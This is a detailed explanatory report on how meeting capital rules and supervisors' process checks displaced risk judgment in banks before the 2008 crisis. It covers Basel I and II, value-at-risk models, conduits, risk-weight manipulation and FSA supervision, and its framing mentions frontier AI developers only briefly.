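# How compliance displaced risk judgment in banks before the 2008 crisis, and whether frontier AI developers face the same mechanisms

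## What it means for compliance to displace risk judgment in a bank

Compliance means meeting the requirements that a law, a standard or a public supervisor sets. Risk judgment is a bank's own view of what could go badly wrong, how likely that is and whether to accept it, including dangers that no rule covers. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, official inquiries and scholars argued that many banks had let compliance replace risk judgment, treating the fact that they met capital rules and satisfied their supervisors as evidence that they were safe. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety policies, submit to outside tests and answer to new laws, and they could make the same substitution.

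### How a bank fails

A small bank might have assets of 100, most of them loans to households and firms and the rest cash and government bonds.

| What the bank owns | | Where the money came from | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 90 | Deposits and long-term bonds | 66 |
| Cash and government bonds | 10 | Short-term borrowing | 30 |
| | | Capital | 4 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

The capital is the shareholders' own money, including past profits that the bank has kept. (Regulatory capital, the figure used in the rules, also includes some similar kinds of funding.) Capital is a source of funding, and the bank has already lent it out along with everything else. Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013), in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, therefore warn against speaking of banks "holding" capital, as if it were set aside. Capital can absorb losses because the bank does not have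 to repay it.

Some borrowers always default, and a bank builds that into its interest rates. In an example from Farag and colleagues, a bank lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them to repay nothing, so it has to charge a little over 5% to get its £100 back. Capital absorbs losses beyond the expected ones. If a bank with £100 in assets and £96 in debts loses £4 more than its interest income covers, its shareholders have nothing left. One more bad loan makes it insolvent, meaning it owes more than it owns.

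A 4% fall in the value of the assets is enough to wipe out the bank's capital because the bank is highly leveraged, meaning it has borrowed a lot relative to its own money. Its leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets, is 4%, which was not extreme before the crisis. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, had $22.5 billion of equity and $691 billion of assets in November 2007, a ratio of about 3% (Morris and Shin, 2008, *Financial Regulation in a System Context*).

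The bank can also fail without a single default if it lacks liquidity, which is the ability to pay what falls due without selling assets at a heavy loss. Suppose that the lenders who provided the 30, mostly investment funds and other banks, decline to renew their loans. The bank repays 10 from its cash and bonds and must raise the other 20 by selling loans quickly. If buyers offer 80 pence in the pound, it must sell loans worth 25 to raise the 20, which leaves it with assets of 65 and debts of 66.

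Lenders may pull out of a bank whose borrowers are all paying if they doubt that enough other lenders will stay. Morris and Shin illustrate this with a thought experiment by the economist Lawrence Summers. Each lender has 10 at stake. A lender who stays gets 11 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, while a lender who leaves gets the 10 back. The bank survives if no more than a third of them leave, which is roughly the small bank's position, since its cash and bonds cover a third of its short-term debt. Staying is worthwhile only for a lender who is more than about 91% (10/11) sure that enough of the others will stay. Summers thought the good outcome fairly robust in a case like this, but the benchmark version of Morris and Shin's model predicts a run. In that version, a run happens whenever the share of lenders who must stay, plus the loss from staying when the others leave as a fraction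 of the payoff when all goes well, exceeds 1. Here the sum is 2/3 plus 10/11, or about 1.58. More cash would help, because fewer lenders would then have to stay.

Before the crisis, capital requirements were based mainly on risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk and adds up the results. Suppose the rule weights cash and government bonds at 0% and the small bank's loans at 50%. The bank's risk-weighted assets are then 45, and its capital ratio is 4 divided by 45, or 8.9%, which meets an 8% minimum. The calculation leaves out the bank's 30 of short-term borrowing. The Basel accords, the international agreements behind such rules, later let large banks estimate much of the risk with their own models.

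### Who is supposed to do the judging

A supervisor is the public body that checks individual banks. In Britain until 2013 this was the Financial Services Authority (FSA); for Wall Street's large investment banks in 2008 it was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A supervisor can demand changes, but the board of directors runs the bank. *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* (Walker, 2009), which the British prime minister commissioned after the crisis, describes how a British board divides this work. The executive directors, who manage the bank from day to day, propose a strategy and carry it out. The non-executive directors, who have no management job there, are meant to challenge the proposal, share in the decision and monitor how the executives carry it out.

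The risk function sits below the board. Its staff measure the bank's exposures, monitor its limits and report on both. Many banks made it part of three lines of defense: the business units that take the risks, then the risk and compliance functions, then internal audit. In a comment letter on draft governance principles, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC, 2015) called the business units the most important line and complained that the detailed guidance contained little about them.

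Much of this work concerns risks that a bank can measure from one period to the next with established techniques. Walker distinguishes it from the harder job of judging risks for which past experience is a poor guide, and gives the example of liquidity in a whole market drying up overnight. A rule can require a bank to measure risks, but it is much less clear how one could require anyone to think of a risk the bank has not yet identified.

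### A bank that passed

The crisis brought several such dangers at once. According to the FSA's *The Turner Review* (2009), countries with large savings, above all China, bought so many government bonds that real interest rates fell to historic lows. Household borrowing grew fast in America and Britain while lending standards slipped, and investors seeking slightly higher returns bought securities that banks had assembled from mortgages and other loans. In 2007 losses on American subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit, set off a wider credit crisis, and short-term lenders began to lend less. Northern Rock, a British bank that relied on such lenders, failed that year. By the end of September 2008 three of the five big American investment banks (Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch) had gone bankrupt or sold themselves to commercial banks. *Changing banking for good*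 (2013), by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, put British taxpayers' peak cash outlay on rescues at £133 billion, more than £2,000 a head.

Bear Stearns is the clearest example of a bank that complied and was unsafe. The SEC expected it to keep a capital ratio of at least 10% under the Basel standards, and at the end of February 2008 it had an estimated 13.5%. The SEC's chairman described what happened next in a letter to the international committee that writes those standards (Cox, 2008, *Chairman Cox Letter to Basel Committee*). On Monday, March 10, the firm had $18.1 billion in cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. Rumors spread that it was short of money, and lenders grew reluctant to fund it. By Thursday it had $2 billion left. On Sunday, with its capital still above the standard, it agreed to a takeover by JPMorgan Chase.

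SEC staff checked the firm's liquidity daily, and the investment banks in the SEC's program planned to be able to survive a year without unsecured borrowing (loans without collateral). But Bear Stearns relied on secured borrowing to fund itself from day to day, and in March its lenders stopped lending on the usual terms, even against good collateral. Someone exercising risk judgment would have had to consider that possibility, whether or not the planning scenario included it.

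Cox wrote four days after the takeover to defend the SEC's own capital standard, using figures that Bear Stearns had supplied. Morris and Shin accept that the firm met the letter of its capital requirements. They add that a defender of the Basel approach might reply that strong banks rarely suffer runs, and that a quick sale of the assets would have revealed that Bear Stearns was insolvent. They concede that runs usually hit banks with real weaknesses. But even if the reply is right, it is a weak defense of the capital ratio, because the 13.5% figure would then have overstated the firm's ability to absorb losses as well as failing to show its funding risk.

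The case cannot show how the people inside Bear Stearns thought, because a bank can pass every test and still fail even when its managers worry hard about the right things.

### The claim, and three ways to read it

This report examines the claim that in many banks compliance took the place of risk judgment, so that anyone who asked whether the bank was safe was told whether it met the rules. This is a stronger claim than that compliant banks failed. The Walker Review came closest to stating it officially, saying that some boards "may have seen risk oversight as a compliance function", designed to meet capital requirements with as little constraint as possible on borrowing. That wording is tentative, and a board that wants as little constraint as possible does not sound like one that mistakes the rules for safety.

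At least three different stories go under this one heading.

On the sincere-belief reading, the people in charge thought a bank was safe if it met regulatory requirements. If so, board papers should show directors answering concerns by citing the capital ratio or a clean report from the supervisor. The people in charge should also have acted as if the bank were safe, for instance by keeping their own savings in its shares and letting it keep the assets that later caused it to fail.

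The crowding-out reading is that specialists spent their days on what the rules required and had little time for anything else. It does not require anyone to have believed anything false. The FSA gave a version of this account about both itself and the banks, saying that preparing for the Basel II capital rules absorbed a great deal of skilled labor and that too little attention went to liquidity. Evidence for this reading would be in budgets, staffing and board agendas. Comparing banks would also help, since those with less compliance work should have noticed the neglected dangers sooner.

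Another mechanism is exploitation, in which bankers took certain risks because they knew the rules missed them. Such a bank has plenty of risk judgment and uses it to find gaps in the rules, so "displacement" is arguably the wrong word. The evidence would be memos that value a transaction by the capital it saves, products with no other evident purpose, and a tendency for the banks closest to the capital minimum to use those products most.

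The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards described two ways compliance can displace risk judgment, and they are easy to confuse. It concluded that the three lines of defense had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", which implies that people sincerely believed in them. Its next conclusion was that banks easily game a regime that accepts conformity to rules as evidence of prudence, and a banker who is gaming a rule does not get a sense of security from it. Both conclusions can be true, but they describe different behavior.

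The difference matters most when a regulator closes a gap with a new rule. Banks that sincerely trust the regulatory measure become safer because the measure has improved, while banks that exploit gaps look for another one. Where compliance work has already crowded out other thinking, the new rule adds more of that work and could make the problem worse.

There are two alternatives to all three readings. Banks may have formed their own view of the risks and got it wrong, or they may have got it right and accepted the risks because they expected the state to pay. Farag and colleagues explain that a bank counting on public support in a crisis has reason to take more risk with less capital. Evidence that a bank complied, took large risks and failed fits these explanations just as well as it fits displacement.

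### Six mechanisms

The readings concern what people believed and intended. Six mechanisms could explain how compliance displaces judgment in practice, and more than one may operate in the same bank.

- *Reliance on a proxy*: people take a required measure for the risk that it only partly captures. The small bank's directors would be doing this if they looked at the 8.9% and stopped worrying about the 30 of short-term borrowing.
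- *Comfort from approval*: they take a supervisor's acceptance as evidence of safety, whatever the supervisor actually checked.
- *Diversion of effort*: compliance work absorbs the skilled people and the attention that other risks need.
- *Documentation in place of analysis*: producing records that an auditor can check becomes the purpose of risk work. The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), writes of the "logic of the audit trail". Box-ticking, which means carrying out a required procedure without the thinking it should prompt, is the everyday form.
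- *Designing to the rule*: the bank arranges its activities to lower the measured risk and leaves the real risk where it was. If the small bank swapped its loans for equally risky assets that the rule counts at a fifth instead of a half, its capital ratio would jump from 8.9% to 22%.
- *Shift of responsibility*: those who take the risks leave it to the control functions, or to outsiders such as the supervisor, to worry about them.

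Some of these mechanisms fit one reading better than the other, because designing to the rule requires knowing where the gap is, while relying on a proxy requires not knowing. Others are harder to place, since a manager may fill a file in good faith or to have a defense ready. One mechanism can also lead to another. For example, a trading desk designs a position to the rule, the flattering number goes to the board, and a non-executive director who does not know how the desk produced it sincerely relies on it.

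## 1988 to 2007: capital rules come to rest on banks' own models

The 8% minimum and the 50% weight in the small bank's sums come from Basel I, the accord that supervisors from the leading economies agreed in 1988 through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Until then each country had its own rules. Some compared a bank's equity with its total assets, and others, including the United States, already weighted a few classes of asset by risk. Haldane (2013), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, explains in *Constraining discretion in bank regulation* that the accord was meant to stop countries from competing by letting their banks run on less and less capital.

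### Basel I and the 8% minimum

Basel I sorted most assets into four groups.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital needed per £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and the government debt of rich countries | 0% | £0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 20% | £1.60 |
| Loans secured on homes | 50% | £4.00 |
| Loans to companies and consumers | 100% | £8.00 |

At least half of the capital had to be Tier 1, which is mostly shareholders' money. The rest could be subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other debts. Many countries expected at least half of Tier 1 to be common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits), so a bank could meet the rule for £100 of mortgages with £1 of common equity.

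The 8% minimum was a pragmatic compromise, according to the FSA, and had no theory behind it. The negotiators wanted banks in different countries to compete on equal terms and thought some banks had very little capital, but they did not intend to raise requirements for banks in general. Basel II later changed the risk weights and deliberately kept the total capital requirement about the same. The international debate had hardly addressed how much capital would be best, a question that required weighing the cost of more expensive loans against the damage from bank failures. A director who took 8% to mean that a bank was safe was relying on a number that nobody had derived from the chance of failure. Almost all the large international banks were well above the minimum, which no doubt added to the comfort, but because the minimum was arbitrary, it was hard to tell how much safety the margin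 provided.

The groups were also broad. A loan to a company close to bankruptcy needed the same £8 as a loan to the soundest company, and it paid more interest, so a bank short of capital had a reason to prefer the riskier loan. Haldane gives two examples of banks responding to the weights. In the 1990s they bought large amounts of rich countries' government debt, which had a zero weight, and in the 2000s they extended 364-day credit lines, which carried no capital charge because they lasted less than a year.

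### Value at risk, from 1996

Basel I was designed mainly for loans that a bank keeps. By the mid-1990s large banks also had big trading books of bonds, currencies and derivatives that they expected to sell quickly. In 1996 the Basel Committee amended the accord to let banks set the capital for these positions with their own value at risk (VaR) models.

VaR is a model's estimate of the loss that a bank has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a given period. The amendment set the probability at 1% and the period at ten days. It required a bank to hold capital of at least three times its average VaR over the previous 60 trading days. Supervisors could raise the multiplier to four if the model's forecasts had been poor.

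Suppose a trading desk's daily profits and losses over the past year had a standard deviation of £1 million. If they follow a normal distribution, the desk will lose more than £2.33 million on one day in a hundred. Over ten days that figure grows with the square root of time, to about £7.4 million, and the capital requirement is three times that, or £22 million. If the past year had been half as volatile, the same positions would need only £11 million of capital.

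After the crisis, the FSA identified this dependence on the recent past as one of the weaknesses of VaR. Haldane notes that the rules required only one year of data, and that most banks used between one and two. If a desk bought an asset that had never had a bad year, the model's estimate of its risk would be very low. VaR also does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold, so two portfolios can have the same VaR of £7.4 million even if one loses £8 million in a bad fortnight and the other £800 million.

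The FSA's other main objection is that a VaR model treats the bank as too small to move the market. If many banks hold similar positions and use similar models, a fall in prices raises their measured risk at once, so they all sell and prices fall further. Measured risk may be lowest when the danger to the whole system is greatest, because low readings encourage banks to take larger positions.

The FSA reproduced 2007 figures showing that the resulting capital requirements for market risk at four banks were between 0.1% and 1.1% of their trading assets. At the bank with the lowest figure, the trading book made up 57% of total assets but only 4% of total capital requirements. A low requirement made sense for government bonds that a bank could sell in minutes, but by then trading books had filled with much less liquid securities.

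This history fits well with the idea that banks relied on a proxy for risk. From about 2003, many banks' assets grew much faster than their equity, but measures such as VaR relative to equity did not rise similarly. The FSA inferred that the mathematics gave boards "false assurance" that they could ignore plain warning signs such as rapid growth. That inference is plausible because the complexity of the mathematics also made it hard for directors to judge the risks themselves.

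### Basel II and the case for banks' own models

Supervisors knew that banks were working around Basel I. According to Hall's *Basel II*, the Committee accepted that markets had overtaken the accord and that regulatory arbitrage, the usual banking term for designing to the rule, had stopped it from working as intended. The Committee issued proposals in 1999, revised them in 2001 and published Basel II in 2004.

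The new accord had three pillars. The first kept the minimum capital requirement at 8% of risk-weighted assets but introduced new ways to calculate the weights. The second had supervisors review each bank's own assessment of its risks and allowed them to demand more capital. The third required banks to publish information about their risks so that investors could discipline the reckless ones.

For loans, a bank could choose a standardized approach, with weights that regulators set, or apply to use the internal ratings-based approach, under which its own estimates of default and loss determined the weights. According to Haldane, a critic of the result, regulators expected finer weights to leave less room for arbitrage and to bring the legal requirement closer to the capital that a bank's own analysis called for. They also expected slightly lower capital charges to reward banks for investing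 in better risk management. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares the principle to a tax on pollution, because a bank must provide more capital for riskier loans.

The FSA still saw merit in tying capital requirements to risk after the crisis. Basel I had made risky mortgages attractive by treating all mortgages alike, and a rule that distinguished a loan for 95% of a home's value from one for 50% might have prevented some of the damage.

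Regulators kept some control over the models. In Germany, according to Behn and colleagues, a bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined each model before the bank could apply it to a portfolio. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters. Haldane writes that the number of risk weights for a large bank rose from five to hundreds of thousands or more, and that once a supervisor had approved a model, the system was "essentially self-regulatory". Approval could now reassure a bank, because it could say that the authorities had examined its models as well as its ratios.

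The internal ratings-based approach came too late to have caused the crisis on its own. German banks began to adopt Basel II in 2007 and most British banks in 2008, and American commercial banks were still under Basel I when the crisis began. The VaR models of 1996 had already shaped banks' capital for a decade, and Basel II kept them unchanged.

### The mortgage formula

For home loans, a bank using the internal ratings-based approach put its estimates into a formula in the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006). With the terms slightly rearranged, it is:

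K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

- K is the capital needed per £1 lent.
- PD, the probability of default, is the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD, the loss given default, is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults. For a mortgage this depends mostly on what the house would fetch.
- R is the correlation, meaning how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The Committee fixed it at 0.15 for all mortgages.
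- N is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse.

The formula is based on a simple model in which each borrower's finances depend partly on the economy and partly on personal luck, and a borrower defaults when the two together fall below a threshold. In a very large pool of loans, personal luck averages out, so the share of borrowers who default depends only on the economy. The formula calculates that share for a year so bad that only one in 1,000 would be worse. Multiplying it by LGD gives the loss in that year. The last term subtracts the expected loss, which interest income and provisions should cover.

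The resulting capital requirement is a kind of VaR, at 99.9% confidence over one year. Glasserman and Kang (2014) cite economist Michael Gordy's proof that, with a single risk factor and a very large pool of loans, such a requirement amounts to giving each loan a fixed weight and adding up the results.

For a mortgage with a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 15%, G(0.005) is −2.576 and G(0.999) is 3.090. The square root of 0.15 is 0.387, so the top of the fraction is −2.576 + 0.387 × 3.090, or −1.379. Dividing by the square root of 0.85, which is 0.922, gives −1.496, and N(−1.496) is 0.0674. So in the one-in-1,000 year, 6.74% of borrowers default instead of the usual 0.5%. At a loss of 15% on each defaulted loan, the bank loses £1.01 per £100 lent. Subtracting the expected loss of 7.5 pence leaves 94 pence.

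The Committee then multiplied the total by 1.06, a scaling factor meant to keep total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. This raised the requirement to £0.99, compared with £4.00 under Basel I. The risk weight fell from 50% to about 12%, and common equity could make up as little as 25 pence of the £0.99.

| Bank's estimates | Capital per £100, before the scaling factor |
|---|---|
| PD 0.5%, LGD 15% | £0.94 |
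| PD 0.25%, LGD 15% | £0.57 |
| PD 1%, LGD 15% | £1.50 |
| PD 0.5%, LGD 30% | £1.87 |

Halving the estimated PD from 0.5% to 0.25% cuts the required capital by 39%. Few people outside the bank could say with confidence which estimate was right, particularly after a long housing boom in which hardly anyone had defaulted. The FSA found that several banks had estimated default rates from current conditions, either because they lacked records covering a whole economic cycle or because the calculation was easier.

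LGD is just as uncertain. If house prices fall sharply, more borrowers default and the bank loses more on each one. The formula raises the default rate to simulate a bad year but leaves LGD at the figure the bank supplied. Under the rules, this figure was supposed to reflect a downturn, but the bank had to estimate it. If 10% of borrowers defaulted and the bank lost 30% of each defaulted loan, it would lose £3 per £100 lent. The Basel I minimum would cover that loss, but capital of £0.99 per £100 would not.

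The formula also leaves out the rest of the bank's portfolio, so a bank that has lent only in one town needs the same capital per loan as one that lends across the country. The Committee chose this deliberately because allowing for each bank's actual portfolio would have been "a too complex task for most banks and supervisors", an explanation quoted by Behn and colleagues.

Transitional floors delayed the drop. A bank's total requirement could not fall below 95% of the Basel I figure in its first year on the new approach, 90% in its second and 80% in its third. For a bank holding only the mortgages in the example, the minimum would have been £3.80 per £100, then £3.60, then £3.20. The floors were due to end after the third year, though regulators kept them once the crisis came. A mortgage bank planning ahead, such as Northern Rock, could still see that most of its capital would soon no longer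 be required. Northern Rock won permission to use the approach in June 2007.

### A warning in 2001

Some economists objected while the rules were still in draft. In May 2001, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) answered the Committee's request for comments. Its seven authors, most of them at the London School of Economics, included Hyun Song Shin, whose model of bank runs appeared earlier in this report.

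The central point of *An Academic Response to Basel II* was that financial risk is endogenous, meaning that it depends on what banks do in response to it. A bank that measures the chance of a fall in prices and sells in response makes the fall more likely, and if the rules require every bank to measure and respond in the same way, they all sell together. The paper therefore warned that VaR could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. It also said that standard models were known to understate the risk of different assets falling together.

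Daníelsson and colleagues also complained that the Committee had not considered how banks would react to the rules. Six years before the crisis, they predicted that underestimating risk "may lead to complacency on the part of policy makers", which would mean regulators were relying on a proxy. Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning while Basel II was being negotiated, arguing that the new rules might increase risk for both individual banks and the system.

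Such warnings weaken the defense that nobody could have known the models' limits, although the people running banks may not have read them. Regulators could also reply, correctly, that Basel I had serious faults and was encouraging arbitrage on a large scale.

### How £100 leaves the balance sheet

The biggest arbitrage before the crisis used conduits. Suppose a bank has £100 of loans to companies, for which Basel I requires £8 of capital. The bank sets up a conduit, a separate legal entity that buys the loans. The conduit pays for them by selling commercial paper (short-term debt, typically due within 30 days) to money market funds, and sells new paper each time the old falls due.

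The funds want to be sure of getting their money back, so the bank gives the conduit a credit line lasting just under a year. If nobody will buy new paper, the bank will pay off the old paper in full, provided the loans are not in default. Regulators classed this promise as a liquidity guarantee, which in their view did not cover the risk of the loans going bad. Before 2004 most regulators required no capital for it, so the bank's requirement fell from £8 to nothing.

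The proviso about default meant little in practice. Banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, and the paper almost always fell due before the loans could meet the definition. If the loans dropped to £90, the funds could decline to renew, and the bank would have to pay them £100 and lose £10 with no capital set against the loss.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, traced how this business responded to the rules. After the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, went bankrupt in 2001, American accounting standard-setters began considering whether to make banks put conduits back on their balance sheets. Conduit paper stopped growing. The standard-setters tightened the accounting rules in 2003, but in July 2004 American bank regulators permanently exempted conduit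 assets from the risk-weighted total and charged liquidity guarantees at a tenth of the full rate, or £0.80 in the example. Outstanding conduit paper rose from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

American banks also faced a simple leverage test, which should have covered assets that risk weights missed. They got around it by selling an outsider a note that absorbed the conduit's expected losses, which was enough under the accounting rules to move the conduit off the balance sheet. Expected losses on highly rated assets were so small that the notes came to only about 10 pence per £100 of assets.

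Acharya and colleagues tested whether capital relief was the motive by studying 126 American and European commercial banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, from 2000 to 2006. They compared each bank's conduit paper, as a share of its equity, with its leverage ratio. A bank whose leverage ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 10 percentage points less conduit paper with liquidity guarantees, against an average of 25%. Conduits with credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but brought no capital relief, showed no such pattern. If banks had sponsored conduits only because they liked them as investments, the pattern should have been the same for both types. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

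The link with the official Tier 1 ratio was weak and statistically insignificant. Acharya and colleagues expected this, because banks set up conduits to keep that ratio looking healthy. At the start of 2007 the Dutch bank ABN Amro reported a Tier 1 ratio of 8.5%, over twice the minimum. It was also sponsoring conduits with $69 billion of commercial paper, more than double its Tier 1 capital of $31 billion.

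When investors stopped renewing their paper in August 2007, the banks still bore the risk. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding that July defaulted by the end of 2008, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee was paid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

This is strong evidence of designing to the rule. It includes two of the signs that would point to exploitation, since the banks with the thinnest equity used the product most and showed no particular preference for the version without capital relief. Acharya and colleagues also quote a piece of sales literature, a 2003 guide in which the rating agency Moody's openly explained that a sponsor could finance customers without "holding incremental regulatory capital".

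Part of it has a more innocent explanation. A bank usually knows more about the loans than a money market fund does, and a guarantee gives the bank a reason to choose them carefully. Acharya and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that it explains guarantees covering nearly all the risk.

The bankers who exploited the rule may also have misjudged the assets, most of which were top-rated or of similar quality. A bank would hardly have guaranteed assets worth twice its Tier 1 capital for a modest fee if it expected to lose 5% to 15% on them, unless it was counting on a rescue. Finding the gap in the rule took skill, but nothing in the capital calculation prompted anyone to ask what would happen if the bank had to honor all its guarantees at once.

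### Top slices, trading books and AIG

Banks could also reduce the capital they had to hold by changing an asset's form or its place in the accounts. A securitization divides the payments from a pool of loans into slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the top one, often called super-senior, loses money only after all the others have been wiped out. If the top slice covers £70 of a £100 pool, it loses nothing until losses pass £30. Because of this protection, rating agencies gave such slices their highest grades, and the slices' prices barely moved.

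A security with a stable price has a low VaR. According to the FSA, trading books grew as banks filled them with complex credit securities. This was partly arbitrage, since the same securities would have needed more capital as ordinary long-term holdings. At the average rates for the FSA's four banks, £100 of assets in the trading book needed between 10 pence and £1.10 of capital, while a £100 company loan needed £8. The trading-book charge was low because the bank was assumed to be able to sell quickly. When the market dried up in 2007, the banks were left with securities that behaved like long-term loans but were backed by only as much capital as government bonds would need.

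A bank could lower the capital requirement on loans it kept on its balance sheet by buying protection against default. AIG, a large American insurer, sold credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. It sold much of this protection to European banks through a French subsidiary that was itself a bank. Under Basel I, a loan guaranteed by a bank could take the guarantor's 20% risk weight, so protecting £100 of company loans cut the requirement from £8 to £1.60. In its annual report for 2007, AIG reported $527 billion of super-senior swaps and stated that $379 billion of them were meant to give financial institutions, mainly in Europe, relief from capital requirements.

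These swaps did transfer some risk, at least on paper. But they covered losses so severe that AIG would have to pay only in a disaster, and the buyers' safety then depended on whether AIG could survive the same disaster. The 20% weight did not reflect this dependence. In September 2008 a downgrade forced AIG to post more collateral, which strained its cash and further hurt its credit standing. AIG's losses came largely from a much smaller book of protection on securities tied to mortgages, rather than from the capital-relief swaps, but its failure would have removed the protection on both.

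### What happened to the model inputs

Haldane showed that the average risk weight at 17 large international banks fell from over 70% in 1993 to below 40% at the end of 2011. Either banks' assets had become much safer, or banks had become much better at managing them, or they had learned to lower their risk weights. The crisis makes the first two hard to believe as full explanations, but the trend alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from moving into low-weighted assets and how much from shading risk estimates downward.

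Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, tried to separate them. They followed 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which won approval for the internal ratings-based approach during the period, and compared each bank's ratio of risk-weighted to total assets before and after approval. For the average bank, the ratio fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 51.5% to 48.6%. This drop alone raised its capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21%, without any new capital.

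The Committee had meant the new approach to require slightly less capital, so a fall was expected. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore tested four explanations: that banks moved into safer loans, that they measured risk more accurately, that their models contained honest mistakes, and that they chose assumptions to reduce the requirement. The fall was concentrated among banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. It was smaller in countries with strict external audits and larger where a supervisor had many such banks to watch. This counts against honest mistakes as the explanation, because they should not depend on how closely banks are watched.

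They also checked whether the weaker banks' loans went bad more often after approval, as one would expect if those banks' models were simply poor, and found that they did not. This is less conclusive because, as they acknowledge, a weak bank may be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad. Their control for safer lending is weaker still. Few banks published a breakdown of their loans, so including it shrank the sample to 148 observations. The average effect was then no longer statistically significant, though the effect among weakly capitalized banks remained.

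Behn and colleagues had much better data, from the German central bank's register of loans above €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the internal ratings-based approach, moving their portfolios over in stages as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, one bank's estimate of a company's probability of default (PD) within a year would determine that bank's capital requirement, while another bank's estimate of the same PD, in the same year, had no effect on capital.

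Banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) were 22% to 29% lower for loans where the estimates affected capital requirements. Yet loans under the new approach defaulted more often, at 2.1% to 3.0% a year, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% for the others. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The shortfall was largest at banks with less capital and for the safest-looking companies, where a small cut in the PD reduces required capital the most. It was also larger when the rules let a bank estimate more of the inputs. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no such difference, but few of the loans in their sample were under the more permissive version.

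The German data show how banks used discretion once they had it, even when supervisors approved every model and the crisis was recent. The data cover corporate loans from 2008 to 2012, so they cannot show what banks did with mortgages before the crisis.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks did not lower their estimated default probabilities for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The understatement was worst for loans made after the reform, which suggests that the models became less reliable once capital depended on them. For example, a loan officer who knows something worrying about a company has little reason to add it if the model leaves it out.

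The interest rates suggest that people in the banks had recognized and priced risk that the estimates sent to the supervisor did not reflect. Behn and colleagues calculated the rates from repayment records for a smaller set of loans. They found that banks charged an average of 8.8% on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the rest, even though the loans under the new approach had lower reported risk.

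## 1997 to 2007: supervisors check processes and banks build risk functions that can be audited

Once banks' own models set their capital requirements, a supervisor had to decide how far to trust the people running them. In Britain that was the job of the FSA, which the government set up in 1997 to replace several specialist regulators. The FSA mostly checked whether a bank had the right systems and procedures, and over the same decade banks built departments, committees and records that made those checks easy.

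### How the FSA supervised a large bank

The FSA had too many firms to examine them all closely, so it ranked them. It launched its method, ARROW (Advanced, Risk-Responsive Operating FrameWork), in January 2001 and revised it in March 2006. The lawyer Patrick Devine (2006) described the revised version as putting more responsibility on firms to identify and control their own risks.

The FSA began a review by estimating how much damage a problem at the firm would do (its impact) and how probable the problem was. It multiplied the two and rated the firm low, medium low, medium high or high, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*. The actuary Louise Pryor writes that low-impact firms got no individual assessment, firms in the middle got a desk-based one, and a large bank got a detailed one with visits.

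"Damage" here meant damage to the FSA's own objectives, according to its handbook, which is preserved in the PRA Rulebook. Manzoor's *Hitting the target* lists these as confidence in the financial system, public understanding of it, consumer protection and the fight against financial crime. The definition covered the collapse of a large bank, since that would hurt confidence, but it also meant that the same supervisors had to divide their time among insolvency, mis-selling and money laundering. The FSA later concluded that in banking the balance had tilted too far toward how firms treated their customers.

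After the visits, the FSA drew up a risk mitigation program, a list of things the bank had to fix. Pryor gives the example of an item telling the firm to produce and carry out a plan for introducing a risk management process. This seems to have been typical, since the FSA says in section 2.7 of *The Turner Review* that these programs tended to focus more on organization structures, systems and reporting procedures than on the overall risks in a bank's business model. The next full review could be up to three years away.

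A bank might fund 25-year mortgages by borrowing for three months at a time. A reviewer who checked processes might ask whether the bank had a written liquidity policy, a committee that met to discuss it and a monthly report to the board. A bank with all three would do well in the review, and the reviewer would leave it to the board to decide whether to fund mortgages that way.

The FSA took a similar approach to vetting people. A bank needed its approval to appoint someone to a key post, including senior posts in risk management. The FSA checked whether the candidate's past conduct raised doubts about their honesty, but it generally presumed that the bank was the better judge of technical skill. It could therefore approve a new head of risk without asking whether the person understood the bank's models, so its approval did not show that they did.

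The FSA describes the pre-crisis philosophy behind this method as a belief, sometimes implicit and at times quite overt, that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers and directors can judge its risks better than a regulator can. On this view, a regulator could rely on them if the bank had appropriate systems, procedures and skilled people. If that is true, checking the systems and procedures is a sensible way to use a small staff. But the argument also depends on the bank having skilled people, and the FSA had mostly left that to the banks.

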